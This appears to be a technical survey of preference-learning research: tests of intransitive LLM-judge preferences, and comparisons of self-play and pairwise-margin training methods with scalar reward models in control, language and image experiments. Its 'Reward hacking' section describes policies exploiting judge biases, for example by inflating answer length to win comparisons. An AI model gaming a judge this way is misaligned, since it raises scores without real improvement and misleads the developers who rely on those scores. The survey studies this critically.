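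In 36 of the 60 sets, the more likely choices fitted a single ranking. Coin flips would produce a ranking of seven items only about 0.24 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets. But only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mix of transitive rankings. A set can fit a single ranking in its more likely choices and still not fit such a mix. For example, if a judge prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 but A to C with only 0.6, the more likely choices rank A, B, C. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A then add up to 2.2, above the limit of 2 for a mix of transitive rankings.

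Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models passed both tests. They regard this as an artefact of averaging. Averaging over order is a reasonable way to reduce position bias, but averaging over severity combines different questions. The results do not show how many violations would remain after averaging over order alone.

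### Testing for a single noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around one ranking could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair of items from lists of 50, with four wordings of the question and the items in both orders. Two tasks had correct answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life), while the others concerned jokes and Moral Machine dilemmas.

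If each option has one score and the noise is independent and identically distributed, choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Choices can violate this condition without forming a cycle. For example, win rates of 0.6 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C violate it, although they rank the options consistently. In nearly all combinations of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more violations than noise could explain. The violations remained significant when they analysed each wording and presentation order separately.

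*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives weaker evidence on this point. Three small language models decided which of two homeless households, or of two emergency patients, should have priority. In a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, the share of cyclical triples falls towards zero as the list grows, because most items are then far apart. Pokharel and colleagues found that the share stayed roughly constant, and concluded that the judges behaved differently from the Bradley-Terry model. But they drew the shorter lists at random from the full one, so the expected share is the same at every length, even if a judge follows Bradley-Terry exactly.

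Rankings from Qwen's choices were the most stable across repeated runs on all four datasets, although Qwen had the most cycles on three of them. A stable ranking therefore doesn't prove that the comparisons behind it are consistent with one another.

### Predicting new choices

A more flexible model will always fit the comparisons it was trained on at least as well, so predicting new comparisons is a fairer test. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and compared a standard Bradley-Terry model with a mixture of up to five of them. The mixture predicted the held-out win rates as well or better in most cases. Its advantage was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

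There is less evidence on human choices than on these choices by language models. Yifan Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the General Preference Model in 2024, reported that it beat a Bradley-Terry reward model by up to 5.6 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But RewardBench generally tests whether a model picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and with only one pair per prompt, some scalar reward can always rank every pair correctly. The gain therefore shows that the pairwise model learned better from its data, not that human preferences contain cycles.

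### When cycle rates mislead

A judge's preferences may contain few cycles and still not fit any scalar reward. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions. As a contestant, however, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. Bradley-Terry then implies that GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but the observed rate was 72 per cent. That gap could partly be chance, but the choice of baseline also changed the rankings, and only a fifth of the chatbots kept the same rank whichever of the 20 was used.

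Ford and colleagues tested strengths of preference directly. They gave six language models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much the price of one flight, apartment or hotel room would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another. If the strengths come from a scalar, the amount for A versus C should equal the amount for A versus B plus the amount for B versus C. Each amount should also match the difference between the prices the person would pay for the two items separately. The models' answers had large, persistent inconsistencies, especially between the comparisons and the separate prices. That mismatch may come from the wording of the questions rather than from non-additive preferences, so a pairwise model might not fix it.

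A judge with a low cycle rate can still be inaccurate. Mistral's choices formed cycles in only 4.1 per cent of triples, but its ranking of the summarisation systems had a correlation of 0.07 with the human ranking. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that prompting a judge to reason step by step can raise both its accuracy and its cycle rate in pairwise ranking.

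Many cycles may be mistakes. In Chawla and colleagues' population task, one DeepSeek model sometimes ranked Denver as the third-largest of 50 US cities and sometimes as the 41st. About 14 per cent of the triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 6 per cent overall. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the data used to train AI judges. That makes sense for factual errors, but it could also remove preferences that reflect a real conflict between criteria.

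A preference margin reflects a judge's mistakes as well as its preferences. A judge's errors about population might create a cycle among three cities. The undefeated policy for "Which is the largest?" would then name each city some of the time, in proportions that depend on the size of the errors. A scalar reward fitted to the same comparisons would usually favour one city, which could also be wrong. The developer needs census figures to correct either policy.

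## Experiments in simulated control tasks

In a simulated task, the experimenter writes the preference function, so no judge can make mistakes. The experimenter can also build a cycle into the preferences and train a rival to search for a policy's weaknesses. Swamy and colleagues compared SPO, their self-play algorithm, with a reward model in simulation. Colaço Carr and colleagues later compared Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI) with SPO. Both studies used computed preferences, not human judgements.

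### SPO against a reward model

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a stronger baseline than standard RLHF by continually retraining the baseline's reward model on comparisons between the agent's recent trajectories. Both methods could query the preference function throughout training and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and network sizes, so they differed mainly in how they calculated a trajectory's reward. Freezing the reward model partway through training consistently worsened the baseline's results, so a reward model trained only once would probably have been easier to beat.

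The simplest preference rule favoured the trajectory with the higher total reward. The tasks came from DMControl, a collection of simulated robots, and each method had 10 runs with different random seeds. This setting should suit a reward model, because a reward for each step explains every preference. Even so, SPO generally matched the reward-model method or learned faster. It also used about 1 million comparisons rather than 2.5 million, although the researchers had not tried to minimise the number for either method. Developers who can easily collect comparisons may therefore not need a reward model, even when a scalar reward describes the goal perfectly.

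When Swamy and colleagues reversed each preference at random with a fixed probability, SPO performed about as well as the reward model in some tasks and noticeably worse in others. This noise makes each trajectory's reward less reliable but doesn't change the goal. If 20 per cent of preferences are reversed, every expected margin shrinks to 60 per cent of its size but keeps its sign. A reward model averages out errors by fitting one function to many comparisons, while SPO scores each trajectory only from its own comparisons with the 100 in its queue. A learned preference model might give SPO the same benefit, but Swamy and colleagues left that for future work.

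### A limit on the last quarter of a run

Another preference required the agent to collect as much reward as possible over the run while earning no more than r_max in the last quarter. An agent that earns reward at a steady rate can collect at most 4r_max within this limit, so a higher total shows that the agent earns reward more slowly near the end. SPO consistently exceeded 4r_max, even though its policies depended only on the current state, while the reward model often had difficulty reaching it.

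However, the reward model scored each state-action pair separately, so it could not apply a different rule to the last quarter unless the state indicated how much time had passed. A scalar reward for whole trajectories could express this goal, as could a per-step reward that also depended on the time and the reward collected so far. The result shows the value of judging whole trajectories, but not that they have to be compared in pairs.

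### Cycles and average behaviour

Swamy and colleagues used three groups of simulated voters to build preference cycles among three options, which no scalar reward can express. Each group preferred one option to another and was indifferent in the other two comparisons. For example, if half the voters prefer B to C, a third prefer C to A and a sixth prefer A to B, the undefeated policy chooses A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6, as in the running example.

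SPO came very close to the exact mixture for a range of group sizes. The policy trained with the reward model usually ended up choosing a single option. In theory, a reward model that keeps changing with the policy could also reach the mixture on average, so Swamy and colleagues gave that policy a bonus for randomness 100 times the size of SPO's and tested different update rates for the reward model. Less frequent updates made the policy settle too early on an arbitrary option, and more frequent updates made training unstable.

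The measure of success was the agent's average choice over all 50 million training steps. An agent that always chose A for the first half, B for the next third and C for the rest would get a perfect score, even though a rival could beat it at every moment. SPO's convergence theorem covers this average, but a developer who deploys the final policy needs to know how that policy behaves.

The same issue arises in a harder task with the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The preference depends on the robot's final position, with a weight of 0.7 on its angle around the starting point and 0.3 on its distance from that point. A position loses on angle to any other up to 45 degrees ahead of it, so small steps around the circle form a cycle. Greater distance is better up to a radius of 10. By symmetry, an undefeated policy can spread its final positions evenly around a circle.

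During training, the robot's final position moved steadily round a circle, which suggests that the policy favoured a particular direction at any one time. If so, a rival policy that went slightly further round could have beaten it. Swamy and colleagues did not train such a rival, and they could not calculate the exact undefeated policy for this task.

### HPI on standard tasks

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested HPI and its PPO-like variant, HPI-Clip, on 13 tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Eleven were standard tasks, such as making a robot walk, swim or balance a pole. Runs lasted 2,048 steps by default, but some ended early, for instance because a robot fell over. Training on the standard tasks lasted one million steps, with 10 random seeds for each algorithm.

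The experiments compared algorithms by the area under each learning curve, which is larger when an algorithm learns quickly and performs well at the end. The table counts a difference only if the 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. In the last two rows, the algorithms learned from a model of the preferences instead of the true preferences.

| Algorithm and preferences | Better than SPO | No clear difference | Worse than SPO |
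|---|---|---|---|
| HPI-Clip, true | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| HPI, true | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| HPI-Clip, learned | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| HPI, learned | 8 | 2 | 1 |

In all 11 tasks the margin was the difference between two rewards, so a scalar reward could express the goal completely. Colaço Carr and colleagues also trained PPO on the true reward. They plot its learning curves beside the others but report no count of wins and losses, and they claim better efficiency only relative to SPO. In theory, HPI-Clip should have no advantage over PPO, because the two have the same objective when margins are reward differences. These tasks can therefore test whether HPI learns a scalar goal from pairwise data more efficiently than SPO, but not whether pairwise margins are better than rewards.

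Colaço Carr and colleagues treat the optimality gap on these tasks as equivalent to the total reward per run, up to constants, but this holds only if all runs have the same length. Suppose one robot earns 2 points per step and falls after 100 steps, ending the run, while another earns 1.5 points per step and stays up for all 2,048. If each starts again after every run, the first averages 0.5 points more per step, but its total per run is 200 points, compared with 3,072 for the second.

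Performance initially collapsed in easy tasks such as balancing a pole. Colaço Carr and colleagues attribute the collapse to new policies being unable to beat earlier ones that were already nearly perfect. The agent's ability to end a run early may also explain it. If margins are reward differences, a better set of opponents lowers the reward for every step by the same amount. This makes no difference when the length of a run is fixed, but an agent that can end the run early has little reason to keep the pole up if each further step earns almost nothing. Adding 100 samples from the first policy to the set of opponents solved the problem.

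### Two tasks with cyclical margins

The other two tasks replace the standard reward with margins that no reward can express. Reacher-NT uses a two-jointed robot arm and adapts the Ant preference to single steps, with weights of 0.7 on the angle of the first joint and 0.3 on the fingertip's distance from the centre. The goal is to trace a large circle with the fingertip.

Walker2d-NT scores a two-legged robot at each step for height, speed and stability, and labels the step by the highest of the three scores. A step labelled "high" beats one labelled "fast", "fast" beats "stable", and "stable" beats "high". A policy that spends a third of its time in each category is undefeated. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe the preference margin as a best-two-out-of-three rule, but their code compares only the labels. A robot could therefore walk badly and still meet the goal by switching between the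 categories in the right proportions.

The judge compares single steps, so a policy can produce the mixture of positions within one run. A deterministic policy that sweeps the fingertip round at a constant speed may do as well as one that chooses positions at random. In the Ant task, by contrast, each run has only one final position, so the mixture has to come from differences between runs.

To estimate the optimality gap, Colaço Carr and colleagues recorded 100 runs of the policy after every 200,000 training steps. They then trained a new PPO agent to beat this fixed sample. HPI and HPI-Clip both had clearly better learning curves than SPO on both tasks. Plots of the agents' behaviour showed that as the estimated gap fell, the fingertip's path widened into a circle and the walker divided its time more evenly.

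Apart from sampling error, a trained opponent can only underestimate the gap, because a stronger one might win by more. If some policies are harder for PPO to exploit than others, the comparison between algorithms could also be biased. In Walker2d-NT, the time shares give an upper bound on the gap. Suppose the robot is "high" for 40 per cent of the time, "fast" for 35 per cent and "stable" for 25 per cent. The best possible rival would always be "high" and would win by 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. The true gap is lower than this if no robot can stay "high" all the time.

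The comparison with SPO is not entirely even. On these two tasks, HPI and HPI-Clip had an extra stage that SPO lacked, in which the policy learned to imitate the average of its past behaviour. This stage used one stored run from each of about 490 updates. Since the latest policy may keep circling when preferences are cyclical, the extra stage alone could account for some of HPI's lead. The researchers also chose the stage's settings by testing on Reacher-NT, one of the two tasks in the comparison.

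The estimated gaps cover only HPI, HPI-Clip and SPO, so there is no scalar baseline on the two tasks whose goals a scalar reward cannot express. An iteratively retrained reward model, like the one Swamy and colleagues used, would have provided one. Colaço Carr and colleagues also left out two methods described earlier, MTPO and optimistic mirror descent for Markov games, because both solve a version of the game that includes a penalty. Their policies would not be exactly undefeated, but training opponents against them could still have given estimates of their gaps.

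### Comparing single steps

Colaço Carr and colleagues' version of SPO calculates a margin for every step and then gives each step the average over the trajectory. An action that gains one point in a run of 2,048 steps therefore raises the reward of every step by 1/2,048, including the steps before it. HPI-Clip gives the whole point to the step where it was gained.

Colaço Carr and colleagues varied the number of steps over which they averaged, which they call the comparison horizon. A horizon of one step corresponds to HPI-Clip, and a horizon as long as the whole task corresponds to SPO. In most environments, performance fell as the horizon grew, which suggests that much of HPI-Clip's advantage on the standard tasks comes from more detailed feedback. When Swamy and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons of short snippets instead of whole trajectories, performance improved in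 some environments and worsened in others.

A judge who can compare only complete runs cannot give feedback on single steps. Even a judge who could would have to make 100 million comparisons if each of a million training steps were compared with the 100 others in a queue.

### Learning the preferences first

Colaço Carr and colleagues repeated the experiments with learned preferences, following a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. They saved 500 trajectories from a training run, sampled 100,000 comparisons from them and trained three preference models. They then ran the algorithm on the task again, using the three models together. For PPO, they trained three reward models instead. HPI and HPI-Clip still outperformed SPO on most of the standard tasks and on both tasks with cyclical margins.

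This is still much easier than learning from people. If each comparison took ten seconds, a person would need about 278 hours to make 100,000 of them. The trajectories also came from an agent that was already learning from the true preferences, so they were likely to include good behaviour as well as early failures. A developer who doesn't know the true preferences could not collect data this way. Each algorithm also learned from its own earlier run, so an algorithm that did well the first time may have had better data the second time, which would help preserve its lead.

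### Other tests

Colaço Carr and colleagues' version of SPO is the closest thing to a replication, but it updates the policy with PPO, whereas Swamy and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC) for continuous control. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe the original SPO as using a learning rate ten times that of ordinary SAC, but Swamy and colleagues list one ten times lower. The new version keeps PPO's default rate because a higher one made PPO worse in all three environments used for tuning. Colaço Carr and colleagues also replaced the Ant with the robot arm because their estimates of the gap were more reliable for the arm. Their results therefore don't show how HPI would compare with the original SPO on the original SPO's tasks.

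Other recent control experiments also derived preferences from a reward. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that preferences could replace numerical rewards without loss of performance on six MuJoCo tasks, but it generated those preferences from the rewards. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to adapt to new tasks from preferences alone. Its tasks included finding a goal in a dark room and reaching for a target with a robot arm. A hidden reward determined the preferences, and the total of that reward was also the measure of success.

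Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest in a lay summary that learning directly from preferences may be more feasible than people thought, even for conversational assistants. None of their 13 tasks involves language, and they acknowledge that it is still unclear when preference margins bring larger gains than rewards.

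## Experiments on language and image models

Unlike in the control tasks, the preferences in experiments on language and image models come from people or, more often, from an automatic judge. Another automatic judge usually evaluates the trained model. A model trained on a pairwise objective may therefore win more comparisons because it learned from newer samples or a better judge, even if the objective itself is no better.

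### The first tests

Nash-MD's developers published the first test in 2023. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, compare the summaries. The tournament had 14 entrants: the fine-tuned starting model, an RLHF model and 12 models trained with a pairwise preference model. The best of the 12 beat every other entrant and won 59.8 per cent of its comparisons with the RLHF model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) quotes that figure, which is for the best model only. Seven of the 12 lost to the RLHF model, including the one trained by pure self-play, which won 48.9 per cent of the time.

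Against the starting model, the RLHF model had the highest win rate, 99.0 per cent, compared with 98.2 per cent for the best pairwise model. An evaluation against the starting model alone would therefore have ranked the RLHF model first. Nash-MD's developers warned that a fair comparison with RLHF was difficult, because a reward model and a preference model may differ in quality.

Three methods for training chatbots followed in 2024: Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) from Corby Rosset and colleagues, SPPO from Yue Wu and colleagues, and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) from Yuheng Zhang and colleagues. In each round, the model generated new responses, a judge compared them, and the model trained on the results. All three teams tested their models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares its own answers to 805 instructions with the model's. The benchmark's length-controlled win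 rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Method | Starting model | Source of preferences | Baseline | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DNO** | Orca-2.5 (7B) | GPT-4-Turbo | the starting model, at 7% | 33% |
| **SPPO** | Mistral-7B-Instruct | a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters | iterative DPO and IPO | 28.5% |
| **INPO** | a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | a preference model with 8 billion parameters | iterative DPO | 42.6% |

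DNO's gain is weak evidence about the objective, because GPT-4-Turbo both supplied the preferences and judged the benchmark. The SPPO experiments were better controlled, because they included iterative versions of DPO and IPO that also used new responses in each round and the same preference model. SPPO performed better than both. Later work has used all three methods as baselines, and GPT-4-Turbo is no longer a strong opponent.

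### Fresh samples and a moving reference

Self-play always uses fresh samples, while ordinary DPO trains on a fixed dataset, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the objective. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a simple form of self-play is equivalent to IPO when IPO is trained online, on fresh samples. The paper also finds that this method may be unstable, and adds a version of the moving reference model described earlier.

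Even fresh samples may not include responses that would beat the current policy. If the policy almost never produces such a response, the judge has little chance to identify it as better. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the regret of standard iterative training can grow exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks. It proposes a method that removes this exponential dependence by exploring deliberately.

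The closest control for fresh samples comes from image generation. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, trained two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In each round, the current model produced eight images for a prompt. Five scoring models ranked them for qualities such as visual appeal and fit with the prompt. The image with the best average rank became the winner y⁺, and the one with the worst became the loser y⁻. The new policy π then minimised an approximation of

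−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − γ log(π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻)) − (1 − γ) log(πₜ(y⁺)/πₜ(y⁻))]),

where π₀ is the original model and πₜ is the policy from the previous round. With γ = 1, this is online DPO. With γ = 0, the previous policy is the only reference. Hu and colleagues call the method Diff.-NPO and use γ = 1/2 in their main experiments. The table gives the average win rate over the original model, across the five scoring models:

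| Model | Test prompts | Online DPO | Diff.-NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.5** | Pick-a-Pic | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | PartiPrompts | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| | HPSv2 | 75.8% | 78.9% |
| **SDXL** | Pick-a-Pic | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| | PartiPrompts | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| | HPSv2 | 75.2% | 77.3% |

The gain of 1.5 to 5 points cannot come from fresh samples or a better judge, since both methods had the same ones. But it may come from a weaker KL penalty. Suppose each image's score g stayed the same from round to round. Repeated updates would then settle where

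log π = log π₀ + g/(γβ), up to a constant,

which is the policy that DPO would reach with a KL weight of γβ instead of β. With γ = 1/2, the penalty is in effect half as strong. A comparison with DPO at several values of β would show how much of the gain this explains.

Cycles are an unlikely explanation, because the average ranks put each group of eight images in a single order. The five scoring models also served as the evaluation metrics, so the results do not show whether people would prefer the new images. Hu and colleagues also used the Pick-a-Pic test prompts to compare values of γ, of which 1/2 did best overall.

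Win rates dropped substantially when INPO's squared loss replaced the logistic loss. INPO's theory assumes that if judges prefer one response to another 60 per cent of the time, it is labelled the winner in 60 per cent of the training pairs that compare the two. Many practical systems always label the higher-scoring response as the winner, so their data record which response was preferred but not the margin, and a 60 per cent preference looks the same as a unanimous one.

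### Scalar and general preference models

Umer and colleagues tested whether it helps to replace a scalar reward model with one that can represent cycles. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a General Preference Model (GPM) on the same comparisons, each in a version with 2 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They then used these models to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and with General Preference Optimization (GPO), a similar iterative method. Within each row of the table, only the type of preference model changes:

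| Method | Win rate, Bradley-Terry → GPM | Length-controlled win rate, Bradley-Terry → GPM | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SPPO, 2B** | 42.1% → 45.6% | 40.0% → 36.1% | +17% |
| **SPPO, 8B** | 40.9% → 41.6% | 42.6% → 39.5% | +22% |
| **GPO, 2B** | 44.2% → 48.3% | 42.2% → 37.7% | +20% |
| **GPO, 8B** | 38.6% → 41.5% | 40.4% → 39.0% | +65% |

The general model raised the ordinary win rate in all four cases, but it also made the answers longer, and the length-controlled win rate fell each time. With these algorithms, using a preference model that could represent cycles brought no improvement beyond what longer answers could explain.

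Their own method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), did much better. It rescales the margins from the GPM's three pairs of dimensions before adding them. With the 8-billion-parameter preference model, GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for the scalar baseline, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), using a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size. Both methods used the same starting model, the same prompts and three passes over the data, so neither on-policy sampling nor much extra compute explains the gap.

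The ablations help to explain the gap:

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward | 41.9% (43.2% in the paper's appendix) |
| GPRL with one pair of dimensions | 44.2% |
| GPRL with three pairs on a common scale | 52.3% |
| GPRL without its drift controller | 52.8% |
| Full GPRL | 56.5% |

The GPM can represent cycles with only one pair of dimensions, because it represents responses as unit vectors, and three vectors at 120 degrees to one another form a cycle in which each response beats the next. Umer and colleagues nevertheless treat the one-pair version as equivalent to a scalar reward. It beat the scalar reward by at most 2.3 points, and most of the improvement came from adding the second and third pairs. This suggests that a more detailed description of quality mattered more than the ability to represent cycles.

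The version on a common scale is closest to the theory. It keeps the preference model's learned weights for the three margins, so it follows a single preference margin except when the drift controller intervenes. It still scored 9 to 10 points higher than the scalar baseline, although its answers were 31 per cent longer than those of full GPRL.

That is the best evidence here for a pairwise objective in language-model training, but the baseline was at a disadvantage. Umer and colleagues measured it at the third pass, after its performance had peaked, and it had no drift controller. A stronger baseline would train several scalar reward models for different aspects of quality, rescale their scores and add them. If it did as well as GPRL, preference cycles would not be needed to explain the gain.

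GPRL also led on three other benchmarks, by smaller amounts. On the 500 difficult prompts in Arena-Hard v2, it won 1.3 per cent of comparisons and GRPO won 0.8 per cent, a difference of two or three prompts.

### Separate criteria and an adaptive opponent

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the maximum entropy Blackwell winner, tested it with an algorithm called PROSPER. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using Qwen3-14B as the judge. Every prompt had its own checklist, and the judge compared pairs of responses on each item.

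PROSPER does not need to train an opponent. With the KL penalty, the strongest opponent for a given criterion is the reference model with more weight on the responses that do best against the current policy, so the algorithm can sample from the reference model and reweight the results. Suppose the policy beats one reference response 80 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. If the opponent's penalty coefficient is 0.1, the second response gets about 98 per cent of the weight.

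The scalar baseline had the same judge score each response separately on every checklist item, then combined the scores with weights chosen by another model. Zhang and colleagues reran this baseline with PROSPER's optimiser. They also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER, one with the reference model as a fixed opponent and one with a single overall judgement in place of separate criteria. GPT-5 mini judged the benchmarks, with these results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

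| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Scalar checklist | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER, single judgement | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Full PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

With a fixed opponent, PROSPER kept 70 to 80 per cent of its lead over the scalar checklist on all four measures. An opponent that adapts to the policy added 0.6 to 4.2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing responses in pairs or from concentrating on the weakest criterion, not from the adaptive opponent. Judgements may be more reliable when two responses are compared side by side.

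Separate criteria helped on Arena-Hard, but a single judgement did about as well on AlpacaEval. No trained model improved on the starting model's average across five tests of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning. Full PROSPER averaged 71.7, compared with 72.6 before training.

### Conversations with several turns

A judge who compares single chatbot replies may miss their effects on the rest of the conversation. Lior Shani and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with MTPO, a multi-turn algorithm. They built a simulation in which one language model teaches another a topic, and the judge compares complete conversations. MTPO did better than the RLHF baselines. In a second simulation with an explicit reward, it matched reinforcement learning on that reward, although it learned only from comparisons. As with SPO in the control tasks, learning from comparisons did not necessarily reduce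 performance when a scalar goal existed.

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2026) tested its optimistic algorithms on multi-turn conversations and mathematical reasoning. The conversations are the more relevant test of general preferences, because a maths answer is right or wrong and a scalar reward can express that goal. Any gain on the maths tasks must therefore come from better optimisation or more useful feedback on intermediate steps.

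### Reward hacking

A policy hacks its reward when it raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It can do this under either objective by exploiting a judge's biases. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, which is sometimes given as a reason to expect less hacking, but it still depends on someone's judgements.

Suppose that each response in the running example has equally good short and long versions, but the judge adds 0.05 to the margin of a longer response over a shorter one. If a policy gives short responses with probability s, a rival that gives A, B and C in the same proportions but always uses the long version beats it by 0.05s. An undefeated policy therefore gives only long responses. Looking for a policy that no rival beats does not remove the bias, because the judge applies the same bias when it compares the policy with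 its rivals.

The experiments fit this prediction. The GPM lengthened the answers in SPPO and GPO, and it did not stop GPRL from deteriorating in long training runs. When Umer and colleagues switched off the drift controller and trained for five epochs, the length-controlled win rate fell, as it had for the scalar baseline. By the end, the runs without the controller trailed those with it by 8.7 points for the larger preference model and 10.9 points for the smaller one.

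The drift controller tracks how much of the variation between responses comes from each pair of dimensions and compares these shares with those at the start of training. If the KL divergence between the current and initial shares exceeds 0.2, the controller reduces the weight of the dimensions whose share has grown and strengthens the KL penalty on the policy. If three shares start equal, this happens when one pair grows to about 64 per cent of the variation and the other two fall to 18 per cent each.

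It is not clear how the controller produced its benefit at the third epoch. In the runs without it, drift ended that epoch at 0.11 for the larger preference model and 0.18 for the smaller one, both below the threshold. The controller would have had no effect unless drift had exceeded the threshold earlier in training. Umer and colleagues also prove that GPRL disfavours a policy that improves on one dimension if its weighted losses on the others are larger than the weighted gain. The same is true of any weighted sum, including a scalar reward that adds up several scores, so the proof does not show that pairwise margins are harder to exploit.

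PROSPER produced a real gain, but part of the measured improvement came from style. The scalar checklist raised the ordinary AlpacaEval score by 4.3 points but lowered the length-controlled score by 8.1, which suggests that it mainly taught the model to write more. PROSPER raised both scores by more than 12 points. On Arena-Hard, however, controlling for style reduced its gain from 6.8 points to 1.9. The version with a single overall judgement gained 1.8 points without the style control and lost 2.2 with it.

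Image models can also trade one quality for another. On PartiPrompts, SDXL trained with Diff.-NPO beat the original model 85 per cent of the time on a measure of visual appeal, but only 46 per cent of the time on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The figures for online DPO were 77 and 47 per cent. This happened even though CLIP was one of the five models that ranked the training images.

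### Diversity and the choice of metric

If a judge's preferences form a cycle, an undefeated policy has to give different responses to the same prompt. Win rates and benchmark scores, the main measures in the experiments on GPRL, PROSPER and Diff.-NPO, do not show whether a trained model does this. A direct test would be to sample many responses to one prompt, measure the margins between them, and compare the model's response frequencies with those of the undefeated mixture. Finding varied responses would not be enough evidence, because a KL penalty also preserves variety under a scalar reward. Lee and colleagues cite earlier findings that maximising preferences without such a penalty often reduces diversity and leads to reward hacking.

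Some training methods also discard the comparisons that would matter most for this test. Zhang and colleagues trained only on the pairs of responses with the largest differences in estimated value, because this gave a better final model. Hu and colleagues used only the best and worst of eight images. Cycles are most common among responses of similar quality, so both choices probably remove many cycles from the training data.

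Evaluating methods by win rate favours those that train on win rates. A win-rate benchmark would rank the sure thing above the gamble in the earlier example, even if the true goal were expected reward. Most benchmarks also use a fixed opponent, so they do not test whether a policy is undefeated.

The main comparisons for Nash-MD, GPRL, PROSPER and Diff.-NPO involve only existing models. A policy that beats all of these models may still lose to one trained specifically against it. Colaço Carr and colleagues came closer to testing this in their control experiments, where they trained new agents to beat each policy.

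### Pairwise judges in training pipelines

Developers already use pairwise judges for tasks such as creative writing, where a program cannot check the answer, but not necessarily to find an undefeated policy. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report for an open language model, describes automatic checkers for tasks with verifiable answers. For other tasks, it describes a pairwise generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its judgement. This model compares each response with a fixed reference, so training maximises the response's score against that reference, which is an ordinary scalar reward.

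*Writing-Zero* (2025) also uses a pairwise generative reward model, but compares each response with another from the same group of samples. The comparison response therefore changes with the policy, as in self-play, which makes the objective close to a preference-margin objective. Comparing each response with a fixed answer would give a scalar objective instead.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) combines pairwise rewards with a curriculum, a planned order of training tasks. It reports a rare check with human judges, who preferred the trained model's creative writing to the starting model's 70.5 per cent of the time. The method used no human preference data or stronger teacher model. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the method did better than training with separate scoring rubrics for each prompt. The human judgements show that pairwise rewards can produce improvements people notice,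 but a comparison with the starting model cannot show whether a scalar reward from the same judge would have done as well.

Some pipelines remove intransitive judgements. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used a language model to decide which of eight answers to a maths problem were equivalent. Sometimes the model judged the first answer equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. The developers corrected such judgements using the other answers, then accepted an answer if at least five of the eight agreed. Mathematical equivalence is transitive, so every intransitive judgement contains an error, unlike preference cycles that come from conflicting criteria.
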